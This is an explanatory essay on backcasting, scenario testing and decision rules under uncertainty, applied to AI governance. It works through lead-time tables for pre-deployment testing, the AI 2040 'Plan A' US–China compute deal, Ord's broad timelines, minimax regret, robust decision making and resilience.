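The Swedish researcher Karl Dreborg described when backcasting is most suitable in "Essence of Backcasting" (1996), which the consultancy The Cynefin Co counts among the method's defining articles. According to Dreborg, it suits complex problems that affect many parts of society, when small adjustments are not enough and markets are failing to deal with the side effects. The time horizon should be long enough to allow deliberate choice, and the dominant trends should be part of the problem. Sustainable Brands' *Backcasting*, a guide for businesses, gives much the same list and points out that forecasts are often based on those trends.

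AI meets most of these conditions, at least for people who worry about it. If competition between companies is what makes AI dangerous, then a forecast that assumes the competition will continue describes the danger but no way to avoid it. But AI may not meet the condition about time, because even if a century of technological progress happens in a decade, parliaments will have only ten years to act.

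### The steps

Researchers divide the method up in different ways, but a basic backcast goes like this:

1. Describe the end state precisely enough that people could tell whether they had reached it.
2. List what must be true just before it.
3. Do the same for each item on the list, and continue until every chain reaches something that somebody could start today.
4. Estimate how long each step takes and find the slowest chain.
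5. Check whether the steps are feasible, and change the route or the end state if they aren't.

The word "must" in the second step needs care because there may be more than one way to meet a requirement. For example, safety inspectors need access to a factory, but they could get it through a law or a contract. A planner who lists only the law may wrongly conclude that her end state is out of reach.

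Planners can also choose the wrong end state. A guide from New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC) advises them to explore a range of possible futures first, because otherwise the future they want may turn out to be today's world with a few improvements. *Integrated Backcasting* (Wilson et al., 2006) describes the aim of backcasting as exploring whether desirable futures are feasible, rather than finding the most likely one.

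Exploratory scenarios can help with the later steps too. Kok et al. (2011) combined them with backcasting in a European project on water management, in which people planned routes to a desired future under several different sets of conditions. A route that depends on cheap energy or friendly neighbours looks much weaker once it has been tested under other conditions.

### Does it lead to anything?

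There is some evidence for backcasting, but not much. In *The impact and spin-off of participatory backcasting* (2011), Jaco Quist, Wil Thissen and Philip Vergragt revisited three Dutch backcasting projects five to ten years after they ended. In one project, companies, researchers and public bodies had planned for new protein foods to replace 40% of the meat that Dutch people ate by 2035. Another dealt with rural land that serves several purposes, and the third with how households shop, cook and eat.

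Research on past backcasting projects found that they could lead to substantial follow-up, but not automatically. The projects on protein and land led to further research and some activity in business and government, while the household project led to little follow-up. Even the successes remained niche and had not changed how most people farmed or ate.

The study measured activity, which is easier to produce than a desired future. It also could not show what would have happened without backcasting, because people who join such a project may already have intended to work on the subject. Quist and Vergragt had taken part in Dutch backcasting work, which helped them trace what followed but meant they were not fully neutral. The results roughly match Wack's experience at Shell, where a good exercise influenced some people but left most decisions unchanged.

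### A worked example: testing before automation

Take a modest end state for AI. By the time AI systems can do most AI research, independent testers examine every new system before its developer uses it for research, and a regulator can block a system that fails. This end state doesn't require anyone to solve the hardest technical problems of AI safety. A planner working backwards from it might produce the following table, in which all the lead times are invented:

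| What must be true | What it needs first | Time it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Testers have rehearsed the whole process on a weaker system | Working tests, secure access and written rules | 6 months |
| Testers have secure access, and the regulator has written rules | A law | 6 months |
| Parliament has passed a law | A bill | 18 months |
| The tests work | Trained testers | 9 months |
| The testers are trained | Money and recruits | 9 months |

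The legal chain takes 24 months and the technical chain takes 18. The rehearsal needs both, so the whole plan takes 30 months. The decision due now is to introduce the bill. Recruitment could start six months later without delaying the plan.

AI might speed up the technical work, but even if it halved the time needed to develop the tests, the plan would still take 30 months, because the testers would be waiting for parliament.

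### Why calendar deadlines fail

A ministry would normally turn this plan into a schedule, with a law passed by mid-2028, for example. But the end state is defined by what AI can do, so the schedule may be wrong if AI progresses faster or slower than the ministry expects.

Suppose the planner uses task length as a rough guide. Today's systems can complete tasks that take a person 20 hours, and she thinks most AI research could be automated once they can complete tasks of 640 hours, or about four months of full-time work. That is five doublings away (20, 40, 80, 160, 320, 640). She compares the time left with two plans:

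| Doubling time | Time left | 30-month plan | 18-month plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 35 months | 5 months to spare | 17 months to spare |
| 4 months | 20 months | 10 months late | 2 months to spare |
| 2 months | 10 months | 20 months late | 8 months late |

Under the middle assumption, the plan would fail even if parliament passed the law on schedule, after 18 months. By then, AI would be completing tasks of about 450 hours, and the testers would have a year of work left but only two months to do it.

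She should therefore attach each step to a capability, for example by saying that the rehearsal must be finished before AI can complete 640-hour tasks. But the right moment to start also depends on how fast AI is improving. If task length doubles every seven months, a 30-month plan has to begin when AI can complete tasks of about 33 hours. If it doubles every four months, the plan has to begin at about three and a half hours, which the systems in the example passed ten months ago. If progress speeds up, she has to recalculate her starting points.

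The 18-month plan in the table replaces the law with contracts. Companies agree within three months to let testers in, and setting up secure access takes another three. Meanwhile, existing organisations lend the testers, which takes three months instead of nine. The testers still need nine months to develop the tests and six to rehearse. Companies sometimes grant such access, as Anthropic did when it let METR work inside the company for eleven weeks. The plan is faster, but its end state is weaker than the one the planner wanted, because nobody can block a system without the company's consent.

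Neither plan works if capabilities double every two months. She would then have to start with much cruder tests or persuade companies to delay automating their research until the testers were ready. There is a limit to how fast people can prepare, so a backcaster who takes fast scenarios seriously soon has to consider whether anyone could slow AI down.

### Theories of victory

A larger backcast needs an account of what success would look like and why it would last. People in AI governance call this a theory of victory, a term borrowed from military strategy. Corin Katzke and Justin Bullock of Convergence Analysis argued in 2024 that the field needed one. They wanted strategists to describe a world in which the risk of existential catastrophe stays very low, and judge today's policies by whether they lead there.

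They discussed three candidate end states. Under a moratorium, governments stop the development of dangerous AI. Under an "AI Leviathan", a single authority controls the most powerful systems. Under defensive acceleration, people develop protective technologies faster than dangerous ones. These end states call for different and sometimes conflicting policies. For instance, concentrating computing power in one national project brings an AI Leviathan closer and probably makes defensive acceleration harder to achieve.

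A theory of victory can be so short that its problems are hard to see. "Governments stop dangerous AI", for example, doesn't specify who decides what is dangerous. "Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy", an October 2025 post from the AI Futures Project, argues that anyone proposing a policy should test it by writing a detailed, plausible story in which it succeeds. *AI 2040*, the long scenario the group published in July 2026, repeats the argument. The group claims that most AI policy proposals fail this test because their supporters discover that success is less likely than it seemed or that the side effects are worse.

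The worked example shows how this might happen. A system fails its tests in 2029, and the regulator blocks it. The company insists that the tests are wrong and warns that a foreign rival is two months behind. The minister has a week to decide whether to overrule her regulator. At this point the writer notices that the law has no appeal procedure, a problem the table of lead times did not show.

Proposals that fail the test probably need more work. Passing is weaker evidence, because the writer also decides how everyone in the story reacts. The test would be harder if an opponent of the policy wrote the reactions of companies and foreign governments.

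### AI 2040 and Plan A

*AI 2040* is the fullest normative scenario for AI so far. Its six authors include Kokotajlo and Lifland, who also worked on *AI 2027*. They think companies will probably build AI smarter than people within one to ten years, and they expect the race between these companies to end in human extinction or an extreme concentration of power. They instead recommend Plan A, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

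ITmedia, a Japanese technology site, gives the plan's main dates:

| Period | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The United States and China make a deal and pause the development of new models, but keep using existing ones |
| By 2030 | Most countries join a consortium that manages AI development |
| 2030–35 | AI improves in stages, up to the level of top human experts |
| 2035–39 | The limit stays in place while researchers work on alignment, which means making AI reliably do what people intend |
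| From 2040 | The consortium relaxes the limit, and AI develops into superintelligence |

Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains how the scenario works in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips and trace existing ones through sales records. They move the chips to monitored data centres, where each side can inspect what the other is doing. A ceiling limits how capable AI may become, and both countries raise it at the same time. All AI research is public. The scenario also includes "mutually assured compute destruction", which is modelled on nuclear deterrence but has chips as the target.

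Even with this slowdown, AI would do about 85% of all work by 2035, according to ITmedia, and the economy would grow by around 100% a year. Rodriguez and Cox, in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, add that only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s. The scenario's authors consider this the cautious option, though most planners would regard it as a fringe timeline.

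Plan A gives several reasons for delaying, and Alexander lists reasons not to delay too long. Arms control agreements tend to break down. The Iran nuclear deal barely lasted two years, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026. A country might also hide some chips from the inspectors, and better chips and algorithms will eventually let small groups train dangerous systems. The two governments therefore have a decade or two to finish the work. The story uses 2040 partly for convenience, and Alexander thinks people should wait until 2100 if the AI systems of the time advise it.

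The ceiling addresses the problem of calendar deadlines more directly than the worked example could. If governments decide when AI may become more capable, they can hold it at one level until the next safety measure is ready. The deal itself has no such protection. It comes only about a year before companies would have automated their research, and the paper's range for smarter-than-human AI includes dates well before 2029. If it arrived that early, the deal would come too late.

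### Where it departs from backcasting

The authors describe Plan A as a recommendation, not their best guess. They wrote it as a story to communicate their proposals and test them. It has a desired end but runs forwards from the present, year by year. Alexander explains that the authors had the American government make only good decisions, while everyone else has to behave believably. The authors treat the consequences of adopting the plan as real predictions.

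This method helps examine what would follow a deal but is poor at explaining how one comes about. A strict backcaster would start with the deal and ask what has to be true in 2028 for an American president to propose it. Alexander says the technology for monitoring data centres would take one or two years to get ready. The backcaster might also notice that, if it has to work at the start of 2030, somebody may need to begin in early 2028, at least a year before the governments agree that they want it. Private funders could pay for the work until then, and Alexander says he has recommended grants for it.

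### Objections and replies

Critics have mostly attacked the plan's politics. Semafor's *View* column said it reads "a bit like a fairy tale" in which leaders set aside politics and greed. Kokotajlo replied that the goal was careful analysis rather than persuasion, and that he hoped more politically skilled people would build on it. His reply concedes much of the criticism. The authors expect China to welcome an enforced tie because it is behind, but they mostly assume goodwill from the United States, and *Additional research for Plan A* says they are especially uncertain about domestic governance.

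A commenter on AI Futures Project's announcement objected that politicians would first have to see AI and rivalry with China as one problem, which most currently don't. He also thought the scenario ignored a simpler and more popular response, in which the government takes over the AI companies. This is a serious gap in a scenario meant to test a policy, because nationalisation would change who signs the deal and who carries it out.

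A backcast can reasonably start from an unlikely end state, but an unlikely step along the way can be a problem for some readers. If one step is that a president proposes a deal to China, a president can decide to take it. A civil servant can only prepare in case that happens, so she needs some idea of how likely it is before she commits most of her budget to it.

Verification raises different doubts. The authors estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion. If a country's stock of chips had doubled every seven months, 1.5% of it would equal the country's entire stock about three and a half years earlier. The plan therefore depends more on the estimate of how slowly a small project would progress than on finding nearly every chip, and that estimate is much harder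 to check.

That estimate would be wrong if somebody discovered a far more efficient way to train AI. In the forum discussion of the plan, one critic argued that public research makes such a discovery more likely, and wanted governments to restrict what researchers may publish. The AI Futures Project replied that Plan A does try to slow progress in algorithms, and that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. It also conceded that Plan S, in which governments shut down AI development for much longer, "might even be better than Plan A".

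Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, welcomes the openness but calls the plan only half a deal because it has no decision procedures. Inspectors could establish that a new system was close to the ceiling, but the two governments might still disagree about whether to raise the ceiling. *Total research transparency would be nice* is more sympathetic and treats open research as the way governments would settle such questions. Shared information would help, but the United States and China can still want different outcomes after reading the same evidence.

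Some readers also wanted a plan for a world in which AI's self-improvement stalls. Alexander replies that if AI brings only a few useful inventions in the 2040s, he is wrong about everything and none of this matters much. But the plan would still matter in such a world. The ceiling would have little effect, because no system would reach it, but the pause in 2029 and the inspections would be expensive, and voters might not support a second effort if progress resumed in 2036. A version in which the deal is signed and the danger does not appear could answer the criticism.

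Thomas Larsen (2026) points out in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* that nobody has publicly worked through a rival plan in similar detail, so the rivals may have hidden contradictions of their own. He is right that a vague plan can look better just because it gives critics less to attack. He suggests that other people write competing scenarios, including ones that recommend different policies.

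### Feasibility and likelihood

A backcast can sometimes show that a future is nearly impossible by a given date. If a law takes 18 months to come into force and AI will automate most research in ten months, the law will come too late unless somebody shortens the process. A backcast may also reveal a route to a future that nobody had considered, which is a reason to raise the estimated probability of that future.

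Backcasting can't estimate how likely a route is to be followed. A route can be clear in every detail and still go unused, as most of Lovins's did. Plan A claims only to be plausible enough to aim for.

Suppose one official gives a US–China deal by 2029 a 2% chance and her colleague gives it 40%. Both can agree that inspectors would need monitoring technology by 2030 and that work on it may have to start in early 2028. They will still disagree about how much to spend on the technology.

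## How can a plan be chosen when the weights are disputed?

Planners who disagree about how likely fast AI progress is can often still agree on a plan, because one plan is usually best across a wide range of probabilities. They only need to agree on which range the probability falls in. If they can't, they can look for a plan that does tolerably well in every future they take seriously, or one that changes course when certain signs appear. A plan that relies on such signs works badly if AI progresses so fast that they appear too late.

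### Planning for the likeliest future

Planning for the single most likely future is usually a mistake, even though it is the quickest way to end an argument about weights. The philosopher Toby Ord shows why in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), using Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast of when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year is 2028, but Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance that such AI will exist by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050.

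Ord divides the same forecast by US presidential terms:

| When such AI arrives | Probability |
|---|---|
| Current term, to January 2029 | 28% |
| Next term, to January 2033 | 35% |
| The term after that, to January 2037 | 13% |
| Later | 24% |

AI is most likely to arrive in the next term, but an official who planned only for that term would have a 65% chance of being wrong. She would have nothing ready if AI arrived sooner, and she would have given up projects that needed more time if it arrived later.

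Kokotajlo is well known for expecting AI early, so the width of his forecast may surprise people who know him only from *AI 2027*. Ord's forecast is even wider. His median is 2038, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years, for AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. He suspects that some disputes about timelines are between people describing different parts of similar distributions. On his figures, one person would be right to say that AI could transform the world within a few years, and another would be right to say that it will more likely take 10 to 20.

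### What broad timelines imply

Ord warns officials against two ways of misusing uncertainty. One is to pick whichever credible date for transformative AI suits them. A mayor told that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't ignore the risk just because experts also find it credible that it won't erupt. The other is to wait for the uncertainty to go away, which may not happen until AI is already transforming the world and only crude responses remain.

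Ord recommends that governments, academics and civil society hedge more against transformative AI arriving early, because that is when they would be least prepared. But he thinks people who already work on AI risk may be neglecting projects that take five years or more, such as founding a research field or training students. A book, for example, takes about five years to have much influence. Ord gives transformative AI a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within that time, so even if its arrival made the book worthless, the book would keep 80% of its expected value.

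On that reasoning, a five-year project is worth choosing if it would achieve more than 1.25 times as much as the best quick one. With Kokotajlo's median of 2030, less than half the value would remain, so the project would have to achieve more than twice as much. Ord adds that work on AI safety may be worth more now because fewer people are doing it. After allowing for all this, he guesses that when somebody's best option takes five to ten years, it stays the best about half the time.

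If transformative AI arrives later, it will also arrive in a less familiar world. By 2035 the United States will have had at least one new president, other companies may lead in AI, and China may have built a strong chip industry in response to export controls. A plan that depends on who runs a particular company today is therefore useful mainly if transformative AI arrives early.

Some people accept that the arrival date of transformative AI is very uncertain and still want most effort to go into preparing for early arrival. They argue that early arrival is easier to plan for and more dangerous, and that work done for it will usually still be useful if AI comes later. Safety tests often will be. Work is less likely to remain useful when a company builds more powerful AI quickly because it believes somebody less careful is about to do so, since the company may itself bring the date forward.

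### How much expert disagreement should count

Ord's main argument for a broad distribution is that well-informed people disagree. Anyone who confidently names a narrow range of years must think her equally able peers rarely judge the question better than she does, when they do about half the time.

Two equally good judges who know nothing about why they disagree should each expect to be right half the time. A researcher who has found an error in a rival's model has a reason to give that rival less weight. But most officials have not checked the models, so the argument for equal weight applies more strongly to them than to specialists.

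Forecasters also disagree partly because they are predicting different events. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted in early 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, had a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Putting both dates into one distribution makes it wider than it would need to be for either event alone. The width also depends on which forecasters the planner includes and how she pools their forecasts.

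But experts could also agree and all be wrong. Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead to correlated errors. The true uncertainty may then be greater than the spread of expert opinions.

If every expert adopted the pooled view, the next person to survey them would find a consensus, even though nobody had learned anything new. Forecasters can avoid this by publishing their own estimates but acting on the pooled one. A planner still can't choose a plan from a broad distribution alone, because the choice also depends on what each plan would achieve.

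### Three rules applied to one table

Suppose a government can prepare fully for AI now, prepare in stages, or wait. It considers two futures. In the fast one, AI automates most AI research by the end of 2030, and in the slow one this takes much longer. These invented scores show how well each plan turns out in each future after subtracting its costs. The regret columns show how far each plan's score falls below the best score for that future.

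| Plan | Score if fast | Score if slow | Regret if fast | Regret if slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare now | 60 | 70 | 0 | 20 |
| Staged preparation | 45 | 82 | 15 | 8 |
| Wait | 0 | 90 | 60 | 0 |

The usual rule is to choose the plan with the highest expected value, which is the average score weighted by probability. If p is the probability of the fast future, the expected values are

- 70 − 10p for preparing now,
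- 82 − 37p for staged preparation,
- 90 − 90p for waiting.

Waiting is best if p, the probability of the fast future, is below about 15%, staged preparation is best from 15% to about 44%, and preparing now is best above that. Two ministers who put p at 18% and 40% would therefore both choose staged preparation. If they put it at 10% and 30%, their disagreement would affect the choice, because the 15% threshold lies between their estimates.

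The ministers can also compare the losses from choosing wrongly. If the right figure is 10%, choosing staged preparation over waiting loses 2.7 points of expected value, while if it is 30%, choosing to wait loses 7.9. If they can't settle which figure is right, staged preparation risks the smaller loss.

Another rule ignores probabilities and chooses the plan whose worst score is highest. The worst scores are 60, 45 and 0, so the government would prepare now. It would do so even if everyone agreed the fast future had a one-in-a-million chance, which is hard to defend when preparing lowers the score by 20 points in the future that will almost certainly happen.

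Minimax regret also needs no probabilities. The planner finds each plan's largest regret and picks the plan where that number is smallest. The largest regrets are 20, 15 and 60, so she picks staged preparation. This rule avoids both extremes, but it can lead her to choose a plan that would not have the highest expected value under any set of weights. If staged preparation scored 74 in the slow future instead of 82, no probability of the fast future would give it the highest expected value. Its largest regret would be 16, still the smallest of the three, so she would choose it anyway.

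The choice can also depend on plans that the planner rejects. Suppose an emergency programme is added that scores 85 in the fast future and 10 in the slow one. Its largest regret is 80, so nobody using this rule would pick it. But it raises the best score in the fast future to 85, which raises the largest regret to 40 for staged preparation and to only 25 for preparing now. The planner would therefore switch to preparing now.

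Expected value is the better guide when planners can agree on a rough range for the weight. Minimax regret is most useful as a check when they can't. Both methods depend on the scores, which people may dispute as much as the weight.

### When the loss is enormous

The thresholds can change a lot if one outcome is a catastrophe. Suppose that waiting in the fast future scores −10,000 instead of 0. Waiting is then best only if the fast future has a probability below about 0.08%, or 1 in 1,250. The threshold above which preparing now is best stays at 44%, as long as staged preparation still prevents the catastrophe. If staged preparation prevents most but not all of the catastrophe and scores −1,000, that threshold falls to about 1.1%.

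With losses this large, most disagreements among forecasters about the date don't matter to the choice of plan. The planner should worry more about whether each plan would prevent the loss.

One objection is that this reasoning can justify anything. If the catastrophe scored minus one billion, a 1 in 100 million chance would be enough to rule out waiting. Sarma and colleagues similarly object that people can defend almost any level of spending by arguing that under-preparing is worse than over-preparing.

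The objection is a good one, partly because remote disasters can also be counted against preparing now. A rushed programme might cause a catastrophe, for instance by alarming a rival country into a race. If such a catastrophe had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in the slow future and took 10,000 points off the outcome, the score for preparing now would fall from 70 to about 60. A planner who counts remote disasters on only one side can therefore make the scores favour the plan she already preferred.

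A planner can take large losses seriously without relying on tiny probabilities. She can work out how low the probability of a loss would have to go before the plan changed, and then consider whether anyone could distinguish that probability from one ten times lower. People may be able to do this at around 1%, but nobody can at 1 in 100 million.

### Searching for futures that break a plan

Real problems have far more than two futures. In robust decision making, a method for handling thousands of them, people propose plans and a computer looks for futures where those plans fail. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) demonstrated the method on economic growth and the environment over the 21st century.

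They designed the method for deep uncertainty, in which people don't know or can't agree on how the system works, how likely its possible states are, or how to value the results. The team began by making four lists:

- the uncertainties that decision-makers can't control, such as future economic growth
- the actions they could take
- the measures by which different people would judge success
- the possible relationships that connect actions and uncertainties to results

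A computer model then combined the items to produce futures and calculated each plan's regret in each one. The first 16 plans set in advance how much faster rich and poor countries would cut pollution per unit of output. One of them, Slight Speed-Up, raised the rate of these cuts by one percentage point a year in both. It had little regret in almost every future when the team used a measure centred on income and health in rich countries. But it did very badly on a measure covering the whole world and its environment in futures where the economy grew faster than countries cleaned up. A much more ambitious plan, Crash Effort, did well in those futures but wasted money in futures where the problem would largely have gone away without it.

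Each of the 16 fixed plans failed badly on at least one measure in a wide range of futures. The team therefore tried plans that set environmental milestones and adjusted policy each year to meet them. These did better, but a computer search turned up futures in which meeting the milestones cost too much. The next plan, Safety Valve, relaxed the effort when costs went too high. *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) describes this kind of built-in adjustment as a way to make sure that emissions fall without the cuts becoming too expensive.

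Safety Valve still failed in a few futures, and the team used probabilities only at this point. They calculated how likely someone would have to think those futures were before another plan became the better choice, rather than estimating the likelihood themselves. The 15% and 44% thresholds in the payoff table are the same kind of number. A minister can usually say whether she believes a probability is above 44% more easily than she can estimate it.

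Lempert and colleagues warn that the method is most vulnerable when the set of futures isn't diverse enough, so they would rather include some impossible futures than leave out one that matters. Analysts can also reintroduce probabilities without noticing, by removing a future as implausible or by counting the futures in which a plan succeeds as if all were equally likely.

For AI, people have mostly proposed the method without carrying it out. *Rebooting AI Governance*, a 2023 forum post, argued for applying tools for decision-making under deep uncertainty to AI policy. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, recommends testing strategies against hundreds of plausible futures, because planning on a contested forecast leads to either deadlock or overconfidence. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends that public bodies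 adopt rules that work under several possible courses of AI progress to 2030.

An actual test would need a model of AI progress, and economists disagree about whether r is 0.4 or 2. The method could still work, because a computer could try every value in between and show where each plan starts to fail. But a model containing only software and chips would miss political failures, such as a parliament refusing to vote for the plan.

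### Plans that change course

With adaptive pathways, planners include possible changes of course in the plan from the start. Marjolijn Haasnoot and her colleagues, who worked on flood protection and water supply in the Netherlands, set out the method in 2013. Planners work out when each action would stop being good enough and map which actions could replace it at that point. They then choose signposts to monitor so that they can tell early enough when to switch.

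London's flood defence plan, Thames Estuary 2100, takes a similar approach. Officials monitor sea level and other indicators, and can bring forward or postpone the decision to replace the Thames Barrier, so the plan doesn't depend on a single forecast. This suits flood defence because the sea rises by millimetres a year and engineers can see a problem coming decades ahead.

A signpost is useful only if the warning time is longer than the time needed to notice the sign, decide and act. It also has to distinguish between the scenarios. A rise in AI companies' revenue, for example, would fit both rapid AI progress and an ordinary investment boom. If the trigger is set at the wrong level, Mengesha writes, either false alarms damage the planners' credibility and lead to pressure for looser standards, or missed alarms let harm build up unseen. Indicators are also expensive to maintain, and without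 steady funding they turn into occasional check-ups that give no early warning.

### RAND's advice on preparing for AGI

In their RAND report of April 2026, Sarma and colleagues apply this kind of planning to AGI and consider errors in both directions. Under-preparing could leave regulators in chaos and dangerous capabilities without safeguards. Over-preparing could burden small companies more than large ones, restrict freely available models and discourage research. The harms of over-preparing are easier to overlook because nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued.

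They then sort policies by how much the right moment to act depends on the timeline:

| Policy | When to act |
|---|---|
| Technical expertise in government, testing of AI systems, tracking of trends, international forums | Now, whatever the timeline |
| Research funding, training and computing infrastructure | Continuously |
| Security and safety measures | When AI demonstrates a dangerous capability, even before release |
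| Help for displaced workers | When the effects appear in the economy, using systems built beforehand |

The first row is the most convincing. Being able to test AI systems will help a government in almost any future, and a mistake would do relatively little harm. The second row depends more on values. The report aims to keep the United States ahead in AI, and public money for computing infrastructure serves that aim in a slow future. But someone who fears a race between countries might say the same spending makes a fast and dangerous future more likely. Lempert and colleagues would call a policy robust only if it also did reasonably well by that person's standards.

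In the last row, only the decision to expand unemployment insurance and retraining programmes can wait. The programmes themselves take years to legislate and set up, so a government that waits for mass redundancies before building them will be too late.

Sarma and colleagues also suggest triggers for reassessing a plan. A government should revise its assumptions about long timelines if AI can complete software projects of several weeks by itself, or if AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research. They don't want governments to respond automatically to these triggers. AI has already passed professional examinations and other thresholds that once seemed remarkable, and policy hardly changed. They think the right threshold is hard to specify in advance, and that people argue about its meaning once AI has crossed it.

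That history can also support the opposite conclusion. Policy may have stayed the same because nobody had committed to acting once AI crossed the threshold. The report is a synthesis that language models mainly drafted under human direction, and it doesn't test whether reassessment works better than an automatic response.

### When the sign comes too late

The triggers can be tested on the earlier example, in which AI can automate most AI research once it can complete 640-hour tasks. If "several weeks" in the trigger about software projects means two weeks' work, or 80 hours, the length of tasks AI can complete must double three times between the trigger and the event. Suppose the second stage of the government's plan takes 18 months, and officials need three more months to confirm that the trigger has been met and make a decision.

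| Doubling time | Warning time | Time needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 21 months | 21 months | Just in time |
| 4 months | 12 months | 21 months | 9 months late |
| 2 months | 6 months | 21 months | 15 months late |

The top row has no margin for error. If the first doubling took seven months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, the warning would shrink to 19 months and the plan would finish late. An annual review would add an average delay of six months, since a sign can appear at any point in the year. Sarma and colleagues therefore want much more frequent monitoring in case AI advances quickly.

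The trigger about automated research is worse for this purpose. In the example, AI doing more than half of AI research is the very event a safety regulator needs warning of, so the trigger would give it none. A labour ministry could still find the trigger useful, because most employers will take longer to adopt AI than the companies that build it. AI companies also hold the data that would show when this threshold is crossed, so officials might learn of it months afterwards.

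Staged preparation can stop being the best choice if signs may come too late. Its score of 45 in the fast future assumes that the government sees the sign in time. Suppose it scores 0, the same as waiting, when the sign is late, and that this happens in half of all fast futures. Its average score in the fast future then falls to 22.5, and it no longer has the highest expected value at any probability. Waiting is best if the government thinks the fast future is less than 25% likely, and preparing now is best if it thinks the chance is higher. A planner who uses minimax regret would treat "fast with a late sign" as a separate future, find that staged preparation has a regret of 60 there, and prepare now.

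Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that watching and updating may be unrealistic on the shortest timelines, and that much of the preparation they recommend would not be finished in time. They propose starting immediately and putting quick actions first.

A government can also do the slow parts of the plan before the sign appears. It could pass a law now that gives a regulator emergency powers, but bring those powers into force only when AI reaches a stated capability. If this cut the second stage from 18 months to six, the whole plan would take nine months and would work with a doubling time of three months or more. Parliament would have to approve powers that it might never need, but this would cost far less than running the whole programme from today.

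Mengesha proposes a similar arrangement for everyone who would have to respond to a crisis. A public authority would keep a register of scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and the resources they had set aside. Some might also post a bond and lose it if they failed to act. The plans would show if, for example, two agencies were each relying on the other to shut down a data centre.

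This conflicts with RAND's caution about automatic responses, and the choice between them depends on the time available. Officials who will have a year to interpret a sign can keep their judgment open, but if they will have only six weeks, they need to have done most of the arguing beforehand. However, the register would help little in a crisis that nobody had listed in it, and companies have reasons to keep their plans vague.

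### Resilience without risk estimates

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide government policy, since there are no past cases to count and no established theory to calculate from. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", they expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, and recommend resilience as the main approach to its risks. A resilient society can absorb a shock, recover and learn from it, even if nobody foresaw it.

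Their proposals include better defences against hackers and epidemics, protection for whistleblowers, compulsory incident reporting, and more technical expertise in government. Many of these measures are worthwhile even if AI forecasts are ignored. A hospital that can run for a week without its computers is better prepared for an AI-assisted attack, an ordinary cyberattack or a flood in the server room. A planner can choose such measures without knowing how the three risks compare.

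Mengesha is more worried but makes a similar recommendation. Even safeguards that stop 99% of dangerous incidents will probably let one through eventually, just as a hundred-year earthquake will probably strike within a century. Mengesha still thinks prevention deserves priority for risks to human survival, but finds that AI policy has concentrated on prevention and neglected what happens after an incident.

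Resilience helps least against a disaster that leaves nobody to recover. It also requires time between shocks to repair the damage and learn, and a tenfold speed-up could remove most of that time. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such a speed-up unlikely, so their case for resilience as the main approach depends partly on a judgment about probabilities, though the case for many of the individual measures does not.

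The disagreement over weights matters again when resilience and prevention require opposite policies. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose confining powerful AI to a few licensed companies, because this would concentrate power and create single points of failure. Someone who gives a catastrophic fast future a 40% chance may want that restriction, to keep dangerous systems out of more hands. Both sides can fund the hospital's backup plan, but they can't settle the licensing question without arguing about how likely the fast future is.
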